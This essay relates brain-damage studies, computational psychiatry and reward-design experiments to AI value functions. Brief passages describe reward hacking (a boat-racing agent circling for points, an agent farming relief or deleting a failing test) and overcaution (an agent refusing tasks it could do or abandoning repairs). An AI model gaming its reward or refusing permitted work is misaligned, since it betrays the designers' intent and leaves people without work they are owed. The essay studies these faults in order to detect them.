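Many studies average each player's sweat responses over the whole game. That can show whether people who sweat more play better, but not whether a person's response affects their next choice. Duplessis-Marcotte, Caron and Marin (2025), in *Unlocking new insights into the somatic marker hypothesis with multilevel logistic models*, reanalysed the choices of 49 players card by card. When a player's response was one standard deviation above their own average, the odds that they would draw from a risky deck rose by 14 percent. This is consistent with the body registering risk, but if the response warned players effectively, the odds should have fallen.

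### When a good deck turns bad

The patients' failure may also have a different cause. Decks A and B look best at first, and one of them pays $100 nine times in a row before a card costs the player $1,250. Players who start well on that deck have to unlearn their preference for it, which psychologists call reversal learning. In 1994, Edmund Rolls and colleagues found that patients with damage in this part of the brain could say that a rule had reversed but kept responding as before. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah later reordered the cards to remove the bad decks' early advantage, and patients with ventromedial damage then played about as well as healthy people. Maia and McClelland argue that people without somatic markers should have failed at both versions.

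Bechara and colleagues answered that a person needs an emotional stop signal to abandon a choice that has been rewarded, so their hypothesis also predicts trouble with reversals. They added that the patients leave a bad deck after a loss, like other people, but return to it sooner. A mathematical model of the patients' choices suggested that they gave too much weight to the latest outcome.

A learning agent with no emotions can make the same mistake. Suppose it updates its value for the deck by the prediction-error rule, starting from zero with a learning rate of 0.5. After nine wins and the large loss, it values the deck at about −$525 a card. Four more wins raise the estimate to about $61, above the $25 that a good deck pays. With a learning rate of 0.1, the bad deck would need eight wins after the loss to overtake the good one. A badly set learning rate can therefore produce the same choices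 as a missing emotional alarm.

Maia and McClelland also questioned whether the signal that guides a choice has to pass through the body. The ventromedial cortex has direct connections to the striatum, which helps select actions, and damage to the parts of the striatum that receive them also impairs reversal learning. The cortex may thus send one signal that guides the choice and another that makes the skin sweat, and a single injury would usually destroy both.

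### A woman without fear

A patient known as SM has a more selective loss. A rare genetic disease destroyed her amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. In 2011 Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported taking her to a pet shop that sold snakes and to a haunted house, and showing her frightening films. She had always said she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one and repeatedly asked to touch the more dangerous ones. She reported no fear each time, although films meant to arouse other emotions did so. Years earlier a man had held a knife to her throat in a park, and she walked past it the next day.

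Her case supports the idea that fear keeps people away from danger, since she could say what was dangerous and approached it anyway. It is poor evidence that emotion in general makes decisions possible, because published accounts describe her failing to avoid threats but don't describe her as unable to decide. She also hadn't lost every kind of fear. In 2013, Feinstein's group had her inhale carbon dioxide, which produces a feeling of suffocation, and she panicked. The brain evidently has more than one way of producing fear, and a designer might want the same redundancy.

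Simonovic and colleagues note that other patients with damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain do badly in the gambling task and don't sweat before choosing a bad deck. But the amygdala also helps animals learn which cues predict reward and punishment, so these patients too may have lost part of their ability to value things along with some of their emotion.

### From patients to value functions

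Clinical evidence shows that a person can lose the ability to manage their life while still scoring high on intelligence tests. Earlier in the interview, Sutskever complained of a similar pattern in AI models, which score well on hard tests but can alternate between two faulty versions of the code when asked to fix a bug. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the two failures have the same cause.

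His inference about emotion goes further than the evidence from these patients supports. The damage was partial, and it affected more than emotion. If one region both computes value and sets off bodily feelings, losing it will produce both flat feelings and bad choices, even if the feelings contributed nothing to the choices. A few more patients like EVR wouldn't settle the matter, because tumours and strokes don't follow functional boundaries. Researchers would need some patients who had lost the feelings but kept the valuation, and others who had lost the valuation but kept the feelings. Maia and McClelland cite experiments on the amygdala that come close to this, in which damage to one part disrupts bodily reactions and reflexes, while damage to another disrupts learned actions.

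The word "hard-coded" has even less support. According to Damasio, people learn their markers from experience, although evolution presumably supplied the machinery for learning them. Damage to part of an adult's brain removes both what was inborn there and what decades of experience had added.

The case also doesn't fit well with Sutskever's point about efficiency. Developers can discard a value function after using it to train a policy, since the trained policy can act without it. If emotion were needed only for training, EVR, a man in his thirties, should have kept most of what he had learned from it. His collapse suggests that people also need some signal of value when they choose. A designer can test this much more cleanly in software than a neurologist can in a patient, by disconnecting the value estimate from a trained agent and leaving everything else intact.

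People can even do better without their usual emotional reactions, as Bechara and colleagues acknowledge. In each of the 20 rounds of an investment game, players could keep a dollar or bet it on a coin toss that paid either $2.50 or nothing. Investing returned $1.25 on average, so the best plan was to invest every time. Patients with damage to brain regions involved in emotion invested more often than healthy players and finished with more money. The healthy players grew cautious after losses and even after wins. Their caution after a loss would have helped in a game where losses meant that the odds had worsened.

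## Psychiatric disorders as failures of control signals

In psychiatric disorders, which usually involve no injury like EVR's, the signals that guide a person's behaviour are still there, but they may be too strong, too weak or attached to the wrong thing. An engineer could build the same faults into an artificial agent.

Computational psychiatry tries to identify which part of the process has gone wrong. Researchers give patients and healthy people the same task, write a learning model with a few adjustable settings, and find the settings that make each person's choices most probable. Suppose two people get the same poor score on a task with two buttons, one of which pays more often. The first switches after every loss, as a learner with a very high learning rate would. The second switches as often after a win as after a loss, so their choices barely depend on what they have learned. The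 fitted settings would differ between these two people.

A difference from healthy people isn't necessarily a fault. In *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, Redish (2021) adopts Jerome Wakefield's definition of a disorder as a harmful dysfunction and points out that harm and dysfunction can occur separately. Synaesthesia, in which a person may see colours when hearing music, is a dysfunction that does no harm. Tribal wars do enormous harm but probably come from minds working as they evolved to.

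### Addiction as an error that never reaches zero

Normally a prediction error shrinks to zero as an animal learns to expect a reward. Many neuroscientists think that bursts of dopamine carry this error. Cocaine, nicotine and heroin raise dopamine chemically, whatever the animal expected. Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, worked out what would happen if the brain treated the extra dopamine as a prediction error. Leaving out the way he handles delays, his equation is

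δ = max(r + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D)

D is the dopamine surge from the drug, and "max" means the larger of the two quantities, so the error can never fall below D. Every dose therefore raises the drug's value again. Without that minimum, the drug would act as a slightly larger reward, and its value would settle at r + D.

In his simulations, Redish gave the drug an ordinary reward of 1 and a D of only 0.025. With a learning rate of 0.1 and no discounting, the value of taking the drug reaches 1 after about 35 doses. Each dose after that adds 0.0025, so 400 more doses bring the value to 2. The user would at first prefer a natural reward worth 1.5 to the drug, but would later prefer the drug.

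This explains why users respond to price, but less and less as the habit develops, because a fixed price matters less as the drug's value grows. It also implies that vouchers for staying off the drug should work best early. Redish thought it highly unlikely that the value really grows without limit, because the brain adapts to repeated doses. When he made each dose weaken the effect of dopamine by 1 percent, the simulated behaviour was similar but the values stayed finite.

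One prediction is that, after training, a drug should trigger a surge of dopamine twice, at the cue that predicts it and again at the dose, whereas a natural reward triggers one only at the cue. Researchers have observed both drug surges in rats, although later work found them in different parts of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain that receives dopamine.

### The blocking experiments

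A second prediction concerns an effect called blocking. If a light already predicts food and an experimenter adds a tone, animals learn little about the tone because the food is no surprise. If the reward were a drug instead, the error would always be at least D, so animals should learn about the tone anyway.

Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this with cocaine in 2007 and found normal blocking. Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders as a Possible Factor*, had a reason to try nicotine instead. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine and can even quieten the cells that release it, while nicotine increases their bursts. They gave 134 rats either food or nicotine. For ten days a first cue either accompanied the reward or appeared separately from it. For four more days a second cue accompanied the reward for every rat. The rats could then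 press a lever that switched on the second cue or a lever that did nothing. The table gives the share of presses on the cue's lever, where 50 percent means no preference:

| Reward | First cue did not predict the reward | First cue already predicted the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 69% | 59% |
| Nicotine | 55% | 57% |

Blocking occurred with food but not with nicotine. However, the rats on nicotine learned very little about the second cue even when nothing blocked it, so there was little learning for blocking to reduce. The difference between food and nicotine was also not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

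Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the rats that had responded most strongly to the first cue. In the seven on nicotine, the share of presses fell from 91 percent for the first cue to 74 percent for the second. In the eight on food, it fell from 92 to 66 percent. Only the fall in the food group was statistically significant. Redish's 2021 chapter treats this as confirmation of his model for the minority of animals prone to addiction, but a test on seven rats could easily miss a real fall.

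Extra dopamine can in principle overcome blocking. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons* describes a procedure in which researchers stimulate rats' dopamine cells just as an expected reward arrives, and notes that earlier experiments produced learning this way. It is uncertain whether drugs have the same effect in most animals.

In another test, Marks and colleagues (2010) gave rats two levers that delivered equal doses of cocaine, then removed one lever and reduced the dose from the other. If every dose adds value, the remaining lever should have become more attractive, but the results did not fit this prediction. The equation also implies that even a new user would learn nothing from punishment, because the error stays at D or above however painful the consequence of a dose. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked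 Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* points out that animals become insensitive to punishment only after long drug use. Its model allows for both this and blocking. An earlier revision, in *A neurocomputational model for cocaine addiction (2009)*, allows at least for blocking by adding a reward threshold that rises with long exposure.

### How much a drug is worth to a rat

Even measuring how much an animal values a drug is hard. In one common test, a rat must press a lever once for the first dose, twice for the next, then four times, and so on until it gives up. Rats work harder for cocaine than for sweetened water in this test. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory let them choose between the two, most took the sweet water. Redish suggests that the two tests draw on different decision systems, one habitual and one that considers outcomes.

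A simpler possibility is that each dose of cocaine, a stimulant, makes a rat press faster regardless of what the next dose is worth. In *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, researchers added a ten-minute wait after each reward to let the stimulation wear off, and rats then worked about as hard for cocaine as for sweet water. Some rats do pick cocaine when given a direct choice, and these are also the ones that will cross an electrified floor to get it.

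Habit may contribute to addiction in people too. *Science in the Classroom's How cocaine addiction can change the brain* describes an experiment with 72 people dependent on cocaine and 53 healthy volunteers, who learned actions that earned points or prevented shocks. When the researchers made some outcomes worthless, the patients were more likely than the volunteers to keep responding for them. But Redish observes that someone who robs a shop to buy drugs isn't acting from habit, since the robbery takes planning. He now considers addiction a symptom with several possible causes, which may need different treatments.

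*Disordered gambling* notes that gambling is hard to explain with any theory of addiction that depends on a drug's chemistry. Redish and colleagues proposed in 2007 that a gambler may learn differently from wins and losses. In their account, a win raises the value the gambler assigns to the situation, but a loss leads the gambler to decide that this was a different situation, perhaps the wrong table or an unlucky day, so the original value never comes down. An AI agent that attributed each failure to special circumstances would have the same problem even if its reward had no fault.

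### Where the parallel with reward hacking holds

Addiction resembles reward hacking more closely than any other human disorder. In both, a learner pursues a signal that no longer tracks what it was meant to track, and more experience strengthens the pursuit. The learner may also be highly skilled at it. Dopamine cells did not evolve to respond to cocaine, just as the score in the boat-racing game was not meant to reward circling in a lagoon.

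The mathematics of the two cases differs, though. The boat-racing agent predicted its reward correctly, and its values would have settled once it had learned how many points a lap of the lagoon brought, so its learning was not dysfunctional in Wakefield's sense. In Redish's model the learning itself fails, because no finite value estimate can bring the error to zero. The closer engineering equivalent is a bug, or an agent's own tampering, that adds a positive number to the error after every update. A designer can correct an ordinary hack by making the reward for finishing the race large enough, but under Redish's original equation any fixed reward eventually becomes too small.

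People with addictions often say they want to stop, and may take steps to prevent their own later drug use. An agent with a single value function has no such conflict. It could object to its own behaviour only if it had a separate estimate of what the designer wants, one that training on the hacked reward had not altered.

### Depression and the expectation that nothing will help

Depression often involves anhedonia, a loss of interest and pleasure. Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, tested whether this happens because good surprises produce too small a prediction error. In brain scans taken during a task that required no learning, prediction errors affected the brains of depressed patients no less than those of other people. The Rutledge Lab's *Does depression affect how our brains respond to rewards?*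 adds that the errors also affected mood similarly in depressed and non-depressed people, including 1,833 players of a smartphone app. The lab concludes that the dopamine system behind these signals probably works normally in depression.

Studies with tasks that do require learning have often found weaker signals in depressed patients. The findings are compatible if the brain computes the error correctly but uses it less. However, the studies also differed in their tasks and patients, so comparing them isn't enough to show this.

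Another approach places the fault in what the person believes before acting. Huys, Vogelstein and Dayan (2008), in *Psychiatry*, describe helplessness as a prior, or starting belief, about how unpredictable the results of actions are. Suppose two people each try something once and succeed, having both thought success and failure equally likely. The first expects an action to work either nearly always or nearly never, while the second expects results to be haphazard. In a standard statistical model, the first person might now put the chance of another success at 92 percent and the second at 52 percent. Both could have had the same prediction error, but only the first has learned that the action works.

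In *Depression*, Huys, Daw and Dayan (2015) ask how an ordinary low mood becomes an illness. Many symptoms of depression are common and brief, and may well be adaptive when circumstances are bad. The disorder begins when they enter a self-sustaining spiral. Suppose seeing friends is worth 5 to someone and the effort of going subtracts 3. After a bad month, they expect seeing friends to be worth only 2, so they stay at home. An evening alone may lower that estimate further. Even if they can still learn normally from prediction errors, staying at home prevents the error that would correct the estimate.

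Accounts like these can describe anhedonia without explaining it. *A Computational View on the Nature of Reward and Value in Anhedonia* (Huys and Browning, 2021) makes this criticism of most computational work on the symptom. For instance, describing a patient as having a low setting for reward sensitivity restates that the patient responds little to reward, but doesn't explain why a brain would adopt that setting.

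### Anxiety and distrust of one's own later choices

Anxious people often avoid situations that are several steps away from any danger. Samuel Zorowitz, Ida Momennejad and Nathaniel Daw proposed in 2020 that a single false belief could produce this pattern. The value of a situation depends on what the person will do next. Someone who expects to choose well later can safely go near a danger, because they will turn back in time. Someone who doubts this should start avoiding it much earlier. In the model, the value of an action is

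Q(s, a) = r + γ[w × (best next value) + (1 − w) × (worst next value)]

where w is the person's confidence in their own later choices, from 0 to 1.

A coastal path has three junctions. At the first two, a walker can turn back, which is worth 0, or go on. At the third, the walker can turn back or step off a cliff, which is worth −10. With no discounting, every junction is worth 0 to a confident walker (w = 1), who will never step off. To a doubtful walker (w = 0.5), the third junction is worth −5, the second −2.5 and the first −1.25. If setting out brings 1 point of pleasure, the confident walker goes and the doubtful one stays at home, although both know where the cliff is and how bad the fall would be.

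Their simulations show that the belief is sufficient to produce such avoidance, but not that patients hold it. Some findings suggest that they do. Schreiber and Hallquist cite research linking a low sense of control over threats to anxiety and depressive disorders. They also report that people with more symptoms of either are more likely to stop thinking through a plan when they reach a large loss. But an anxious person may instead overestimate how likely or how bad the danger is. Bishop and Gagne (2018), in *Anxiety, Depression, and Decision Making*, concluded that researchers had not yet identified the exact biases in either condition. Letting another person make the later choices could separate the explanations, because it should reassure people who distrust themselves but not those who overestimate the danger.

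Low confidence is sometimes correct. An agent that takes a random action one time in ten, as many do during training, might step off the cliff, so it should keep its distance. If it still rates the path as dangerous after the random actions stop, it will avoid useful work for no reason.

### Bipolar disorder and mood that feeds itself

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and episodes of mania, during which they may be energetic, overconfident and reckless. In Eldar and Niv's model, a single surprise sets off endless mood swings if mood affects perceived reward strongly enough. This is an attractive account of the disorder because it doesn't need a separate cause for each episode.

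Much of the evidence is indirect. Eldar and Niv identified players with unstable moods by questionnaire, not by diagnosis. Fulford and colleagues did study people with bipolar disorder, and found that they eased off less than others after unexpectedly good progress. This could be because rewards seemed larger to them in a good mood, but it could also be because they had more ambitious goals.

The feedback is also hard to measure in individual patients. When Carrillo and colleagues retested healthy volunteers, estimates of this effect varied about 1.5 to 2.7 times as much within a person as between people, depending on the task. A doctor who used this measure before and after a treatment could not tell improvement from noise.

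Laboratory sessions also last less than two hours, while episodes of mania or depression last for days, weeks or months. In Carrillo and colleagues' simulations, the number of mood ratings mattered more than how close together they were, and estimates tended to improve when the same number of ratings covered a longer series of events. Occasional ratings over several months could therefore be more useful than frequent ones over an afternoon.

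### Emotion that shortens the list of options

Strong emotion can make people act rashly even if they have no lasting disorder, although the tendency is common in several disorders, including bulimia and borderline personality disorder. Schreiber and Hallquist give the example of Ada, who argues with her boyfriend about what dessert to take to a party. She feels ashamed and goes for a walk, but it doesn't help, and she passes a bar. She considers drinking, finding some way to calm herself, or going home to talk. She no longer considers watching television, which was her plan an hour ago. When she imagines the talk, she stops at the shouting she expects and never considers the reconciliation that might follow. She goes into the bar and drinks heavily.

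They propose that emotion changes four things: whether a person acts at all, which actions they consider, how they compare those actions, and how vigorously they carry out the one they choose. The range of actions narrows because the person's goal changes and because they remember what helped in the same state before. Ada has learned that alcohol reduces shame, so she values drinking more when she is ashamed than on an ordinary evening. That value is accurate for the next hour but far too high once the next day is taken into account.

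Schreiber and Hallquist attribute part of this to stress chemistry. Moderate noradrenaline helps the prefrontal cortex plan, but very high levels disrupt it. Stress hormones called glucocorticoids make the dopamine system respond more strongly to reward cues, such as the bar's sign. Experiments support several of these links separately, but the complete account is still a proposal. The review suggests testing it by inducing a negative emotion, measuring the hormones and the choices, scanning the brain, and then altering the hormones with drugs.

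In existing studies, people prone to rash action don't seem to have stronger emotions than others, but they regulate them less effectively. Patients in particular have trouble holding back a response they have started. Never thinking of a better option is a different problem, and ordinary tests of self-control can't measure it because they usually offer only one response to suppress.

### What patients' choices can establish

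Most of this research compares people who already have a disorder with people who don't. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, from Neuroscience News, reports weaker prediction-error signals in people with cocaine addiction. The drug may have weakened the signals, or people with weak signals may be more likely to become addicted. Medication also complicates these comparisons. Healthy people whose striatum responds more to an expected reward tend to respond less to prediction errors. Researchers did not find this pattern in medicated patients with bipolar or major depression, but the medication could be responsible.

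Following patients through treatment gives better evidence. In one group with depression, some learning settings moved towards normal as symptoms improved after cognitive behavioural therapy. But the change in learning may have been a result of the improvement in symptoms rather than its cause.

Schreiber and Hallquist list small clinical samples, frequent false positives and unreliable tasks among the weaknesses of the field. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* questions whether models built on prediction errors match what people with addictions experience. The models are more convincing as demonstrations that a particular fault can produce a particular kind of behaviour. A designer can use them this way even if psychiatrists eventually reject them as explanations of illness.

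### Checks on an artificial control signal

A designer can look for two of these faults by giving an agent the same reward for the same action many times. Its average prediction error should fall to about zero and its values should settle. If the error stays positive, something is adding to it, as the drug does in Redish's equation. The designer can then introduce one surprise and see whether the disturbance dies out or keeps oscillating. The agent that circled in the lagoon could pass both tests, so the designer also has to compare what an agent does with the intended outcome.

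Excessive caution is harder to notice because it produces no accidents. If an agent has stopped using a tool after a few failures, its logs will contain no evidence that the tool now works. The agent should occasionally retry the tool in situations where a failure would do little harm. After training, the designer should also compare the agent's expected error rate with its actual one, since an agent that overestimates its error rate will refuse tasks it could do.

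If an alarm narrows the actions an agent considers, those actions should always include stopping to ask a person. An agent that recalls only what ended the last alarm may choose the equivalent of Ada's drink, such as deleting a failing test.

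## Simulated agents with evolved or emotion-like rewards

A programmer can rerun a simulated agent's life with different reward signals and compare the resulting lives, which a psychiatrist can't do with a patient. Such simulations can test whether designers should reward an agent for what they want or for something else.

### Searching for a reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of reward as a search problem. The designer first fixes a learning agent, a range of environments it might be born into, and a measure of fitness that scores its whole life. The designer then picks a candidate reward function, which is a rule that turns each state into a number, lets the agent learn from it for a lifetime, and records the fitness. After many lifetimes in different environments, each candidate has an average score. The optimal reward function, r*,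 is the one with the highest:

r* = the r that maximizes E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of one lifetime, F(h) is its fitness, and E is the average over environments and chance events. The agent never receives F and only tries to collect r.

The method nests one search inside another. The outer search represents evolution and can build in only what helps across the whole range of environments, such as the value of water. The inner search is the agent's own learning, which finds where the water is in its particular environment. The designer can include fitness itself among the candidate rewards, so the best candidate can never do worse than fitness on average, and the experiments tested whether it does better.

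### Hunger and thirst on a grid

The first test took place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. In each environment, one corner always had food and another always had water, but the corners differed between environments. Eating relieved the agent's hunger for one step and added one point of fitness. Drinking added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. After drinking, the agent had a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

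The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that learns a value for each action in each state, and it lived for 75,000 steps. Singh and his co-authors tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way.

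Only a narrow range of penalties did better than ignoring thirst altogether. A drink lasts ten steps on average, so at 0.04 a step it is worth about 0.4 points to a hungry agent, slightly less than a meal. If the penalty were 0.4, a drink would be worth about 4 points, and an agent could earn more by staying near the water than by eating. Some candidates did produce agents that were hardly ever thirsty but ate too little. A designer who correctly guesses that drinking deserves a reward can therefore still make the agent worse by choosing the wrong amount.

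The bottom row of the table is harder to interpret because it assigns a higher reward to being thirsty than to not being thirsty. Agents spent so little time in the two states in that row that Singh and colleagues left them out of their analysis of thirst. A search of this kind can find reward values that work for no reason a person would recognize.

### Play that pays later

A second experiment replaced food and water with two boxes. Each closed box contained food, which escaped unless the agent ate it on the step after opening the box. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 steps of the agent's 20,000-step life.

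The best reward in that version penalized a hungry agent by 0.01 on steps when a box was half open and by 0.05 on other steps. Agents with this reward opened boxes throughout the first half, when there was no food. When food appeared, they had already learned how to reach and open the boxes, whereas agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that boxes contained food.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, compare the box-opening to play. They conclude there is no sharp line between doing something for its own sake and doing it for a result. Evolution made both eating and play rewarding because both tended to precede reproductive success, though the delay is longer for play. The reward for opening boxes also had to be the right size. Some candidate reward functions produced agents that kept both boxes open more often than the best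 reward function's agents did, but didn't stop to eat.

### Why fitness can be a poor reward

An agent with unlimited time and ability would need no reward except fitness. In the experiments above, the agents' lives were too short to learn the best policy from fitness alone. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) extends the idea to other limits and proposes that a good reward makes up for what a particular agent can't do.

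Their clearest example is a simulated bird that looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. When it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, but the bird can't see a worm until it gets there. The bird plans using a model it learns from experience. The model has no record of which corridors the bird has just searched, and it wrongly predicts worms where the bird has found them before.

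The winning reward combined two terms. One paid 0.147 for eating. The other paid 0.989 × (1 − 1/c), where c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this place. The second term is zero for an action the bird has only just taken, and close to 0.989 for one it hasn't tried there in a long time. Singh and colleagues report the average number of worms in 10,000 steps:

| Reward | Worms eaten |
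|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating and neglected actions | 408.7 |

Rewarding the bird only for eating worms, which was the designer's goal, worked worse than giving it no reward, because the bird got stuck where its faulty model predicted food. The reward that produced the most worms weighted variety nearly seven times as heavily as worms. In a longer run, Sorg and colleagues found that a bird with this reward ate about 65 percent as many worms as one whose model kept track of where it had looked.

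They also varied how far ahead a bird could plan when it could see the worm. With no planning, the bird moved at random, so the reward made no difference. With eight steps of planning, enough to reach the worm from anywhere, the bird did as well with a reward for eating alone as with any other reward. Between these extremes the extra reward helped, sometimes as much as two more steps of planning. So the benefit should shrink as agents improve. It may even reverse, because a bird that gained the ability to see worms but kept the old reward would still earn most of its points by wandering. A designer who upgrades an agent has to check whether its extra rewards still help.

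In a third environment, the direct route to the worm led through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. The best reward penalized the bird for going where its predictions had recently been wrong and gave a small bonus for actions it had rarely tried. With this reward, the bird took a longer route and ate 89.5 worms per 1,000 steps, compared with 13.8 when it was rewarded only for eating and 90.3 on the best possible route. The same reward worked almost as well in another grid, where a fan blew the bird off course. To calculate the penalty, the program only keeps running averages of its prediction errors and squares them. Errors due to chance roughly cancel out in the averages, while errors from a faulty model don't. An observer might describe the resulting behavior as unease in places the bird doesn't understand.

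### Added rewards that an agent can't farm

None of these extra rewards came with a guarantee. The search simply discarded the ones that led agents astray. A designer who can't afford such a search may prefer an added reward that provably leaves the best policy alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form that does this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to each step the reward

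F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state the agent leaves, s′ is the state it enters and γ is the discount factor. Over a lifetime that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The remaining term depends only on where the agent started, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the best policy is still the best. In a task that ends, the designer gets the same result by giving every final state a potential of zero.

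Other added rewards can break this. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 point per move and receives 100 at the goal. Suppose the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. One move forward and one move back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the cyclist can gain points forever by repeating them. If the 3 points come from a potential that rises by 3 with each square, a move back also loses 3 extra points. The round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2 points, the same as with no added reward. Researchers who trained a simulated cyclist in 1998 rewarded progress towards the goal without a matching penalty for moving away, and their agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

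Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. This matters for designers who want to reward an agent's emotional state. They could set Φ to minus the agent's level of fear, so that the agent loses points when it becomes afraid and regains them when it calms down. An agent that went from calm to fear and back to calm would gain nothing. But if the designers rewarded relief without penalizing fear, the agent could gain reward by repeatedly scaring itself.

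This guarantee limits what the added rewards can do. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora proves that an agent with these rewards learns just as if it had started with different value estimates. Experience gradually overwrites their effect, so they could not have given the bird in the corridors the lasting push to explore that it needed. Shaping of this kind also preserves any fault in the original reward. Adding it to the boat-racing game would have left circling in the lagoon as rewarding as before.

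*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested the method on a humanoid robot learning to run. The method sped up learning only marginally compared with ordinary added rewards, but its results depended less on how large the designer made the rewards.

### A fear that doesn't forget

An agent that learns with a neural network can forget the catastrophes it has learned to avoid. As it avoids them, they make up less and less of its recent experience, and its value estimates for dangerous states drift until it tries one again. A larger punishment doesn't solve this, because the agent forgets that too. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) found that a standard agent kept returning to catastrophe for as long as it went on learning, even in very simple problems.

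Their solution was a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within a set number of steps. After each disaster, the program puts the steps that led up to it into a permanent store of dangerous states, and it puts earlier steps into a store of safe ones. It trains the second network on equal numbers from each. The learning agent then aims for

r + (best next value) − λ × fear(s′)

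where fear(s′) is the predicted probability and λ (lambda) sets how much it counts.

With this addition, agents in the simple problems learned to avoid catastrophe indefinitely. On Atari video games, where losing a life counted as a catastrophe, they scored higher than the standard agent at Seaquest and Asteroids and improved most at Freeway. The number of steps before a catastrophe that counted as dangerous had to be large enough, because otherwise the warning came too late to avoid it.

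This penalty is not potential-based, so it can change the best policy. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of its time in dangerous states, an agent that learns the best policy under the penalty loses at most λε per step on average. With λ = 0.5 and 2 percent of the time in danger, the loss is at most 0.01. But some jobs consist mostly of dangerous states. For an agent that repairs a live database, ε might be 0.8. The limit is then 0.4, which gives little reassurance, and the agent might learn not to make repairs at all.

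### Appraisal and dissatisfaction

Psychologists who study appraisal hold that emotions come from evaluating an event, for instance as new, welcome or under one's control. In *Learning by Appraising* (2014), Pedro Sequeira, Francisco Melo and Ana Paiva turned four such evaluations into reward terms and searched for the best weight for each, much as Singh and his co-authors had done. In simulated foraging tasks, their agents did better than agents rewarded only for the goal. The researchers conclude that emotions offer useful clues for designing rewards that help agents overcome limited perception.

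The comparison is biased towards the emotional agents, because they had a search for good weights and several extra sources of information, while the baseline agents had neither. The bird in the corridors improved just as much from a reward term that was not called an emotion. Isolating appraisal theory's contribution would require running the same search over an equal number of terms chosen without the theory.

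Sequeira, Melo and Paiva came closer to this in a later study, *Emergence of Emotional Appraisal Signals in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They asked whether emotional appraisal is the best addition to what an agent perceives. They let an evolutionary program build reward terms from basic quantities, with no emotional labels, and kept the most useful ones. Several resembled appraisals proposed by psychologists, and they also worked in environments other than those they evolved in. This is better evidence that appraisal theory describes something useful, although the researchers judged the resemblance after seeing the results.

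Rachit Dubey, Thomas Griffiths and Peter Dayan tested a less welcome emotion in *The pursuit of happiness* in 2022. People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they might have. The simulated agents' reward therefore combined three terms:

w₁ × r + w₂ × (r − expected reward) + w₃ × (r − aspiration)

The aspiration is a fixed standard, and the three weights set how much each term counts. In a wide range of environments, agents with the added terms learned faster and collected more of the task's own reward than ordinary agents. They were also less happy, if happiness is defined as the total reward from this formula.

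Comparison worked mainly by making agents explore. Suppose the aspiration is 0.3 and a familiar square gives no reward. Each visit then scores −0.3, while an untried square keeps its starting value of 0, so the agent tries the new one. The best fitness-based rewards in the hungry-thirsty grid also encouraged exploration, by making every hungry step slightly negative. Dissatisfaction of this sort acts as an exploration bonus. It did harm when the aspiration was too high or when an environment offered many similar options, because the agents kept looking for something better than the best available.

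### Robots that evolved caution

The agents in all these studies learned from a reward, but Pacella, Ponticorvo and colleagues (2017) let evolution set the whole policy in *Basic emotions and adaptation. A computational and evolutionary model*. Their simulated robots looked at 16 identical objects on a board and could press one button to keep an object or another to discard it. A robot should keep every object in a safe trial and discard every object in a dangerous one. Since the objects looked the same in both, the robot had to act to find out which kind of trial it was in.

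Each robot had a "fear" input that rose with its mistakes and a "safety" input that rose with its correct choices. The fear input stood at about 0.05 with no mistakes and passed 0.5 at the fifth. Most robots also had a clock, and some had recurrent connections, which give a network a short-term memory. The programmers started with 100 random robots, copied the best 20 with small mutations, and repeated this for 5,000 generations. The table shows the fitness of the best robots and how many of the 16 objects they handled correctly in a later test:

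| Robot | Fitness | Correct in safe trials | Correct in dangerous trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock and short-term memory | 7.51 | 10.0 | 10.3 |
| Clock only | 6.94 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
| Short-term memory only | 3.39 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Neither | −0.50 | 2.2 | 3.6 |

The successful robots began by keeping objects, as if the board were safe, and then changed their behaviour according to the outcome. Correct choices earned more later in a trial, so a robot could experiment early on without losing much reward. This switch, which nobody programmed, fits the functional definition of emotion because a temporary state built up from a few bad experiences changed what the robot did with every later object.

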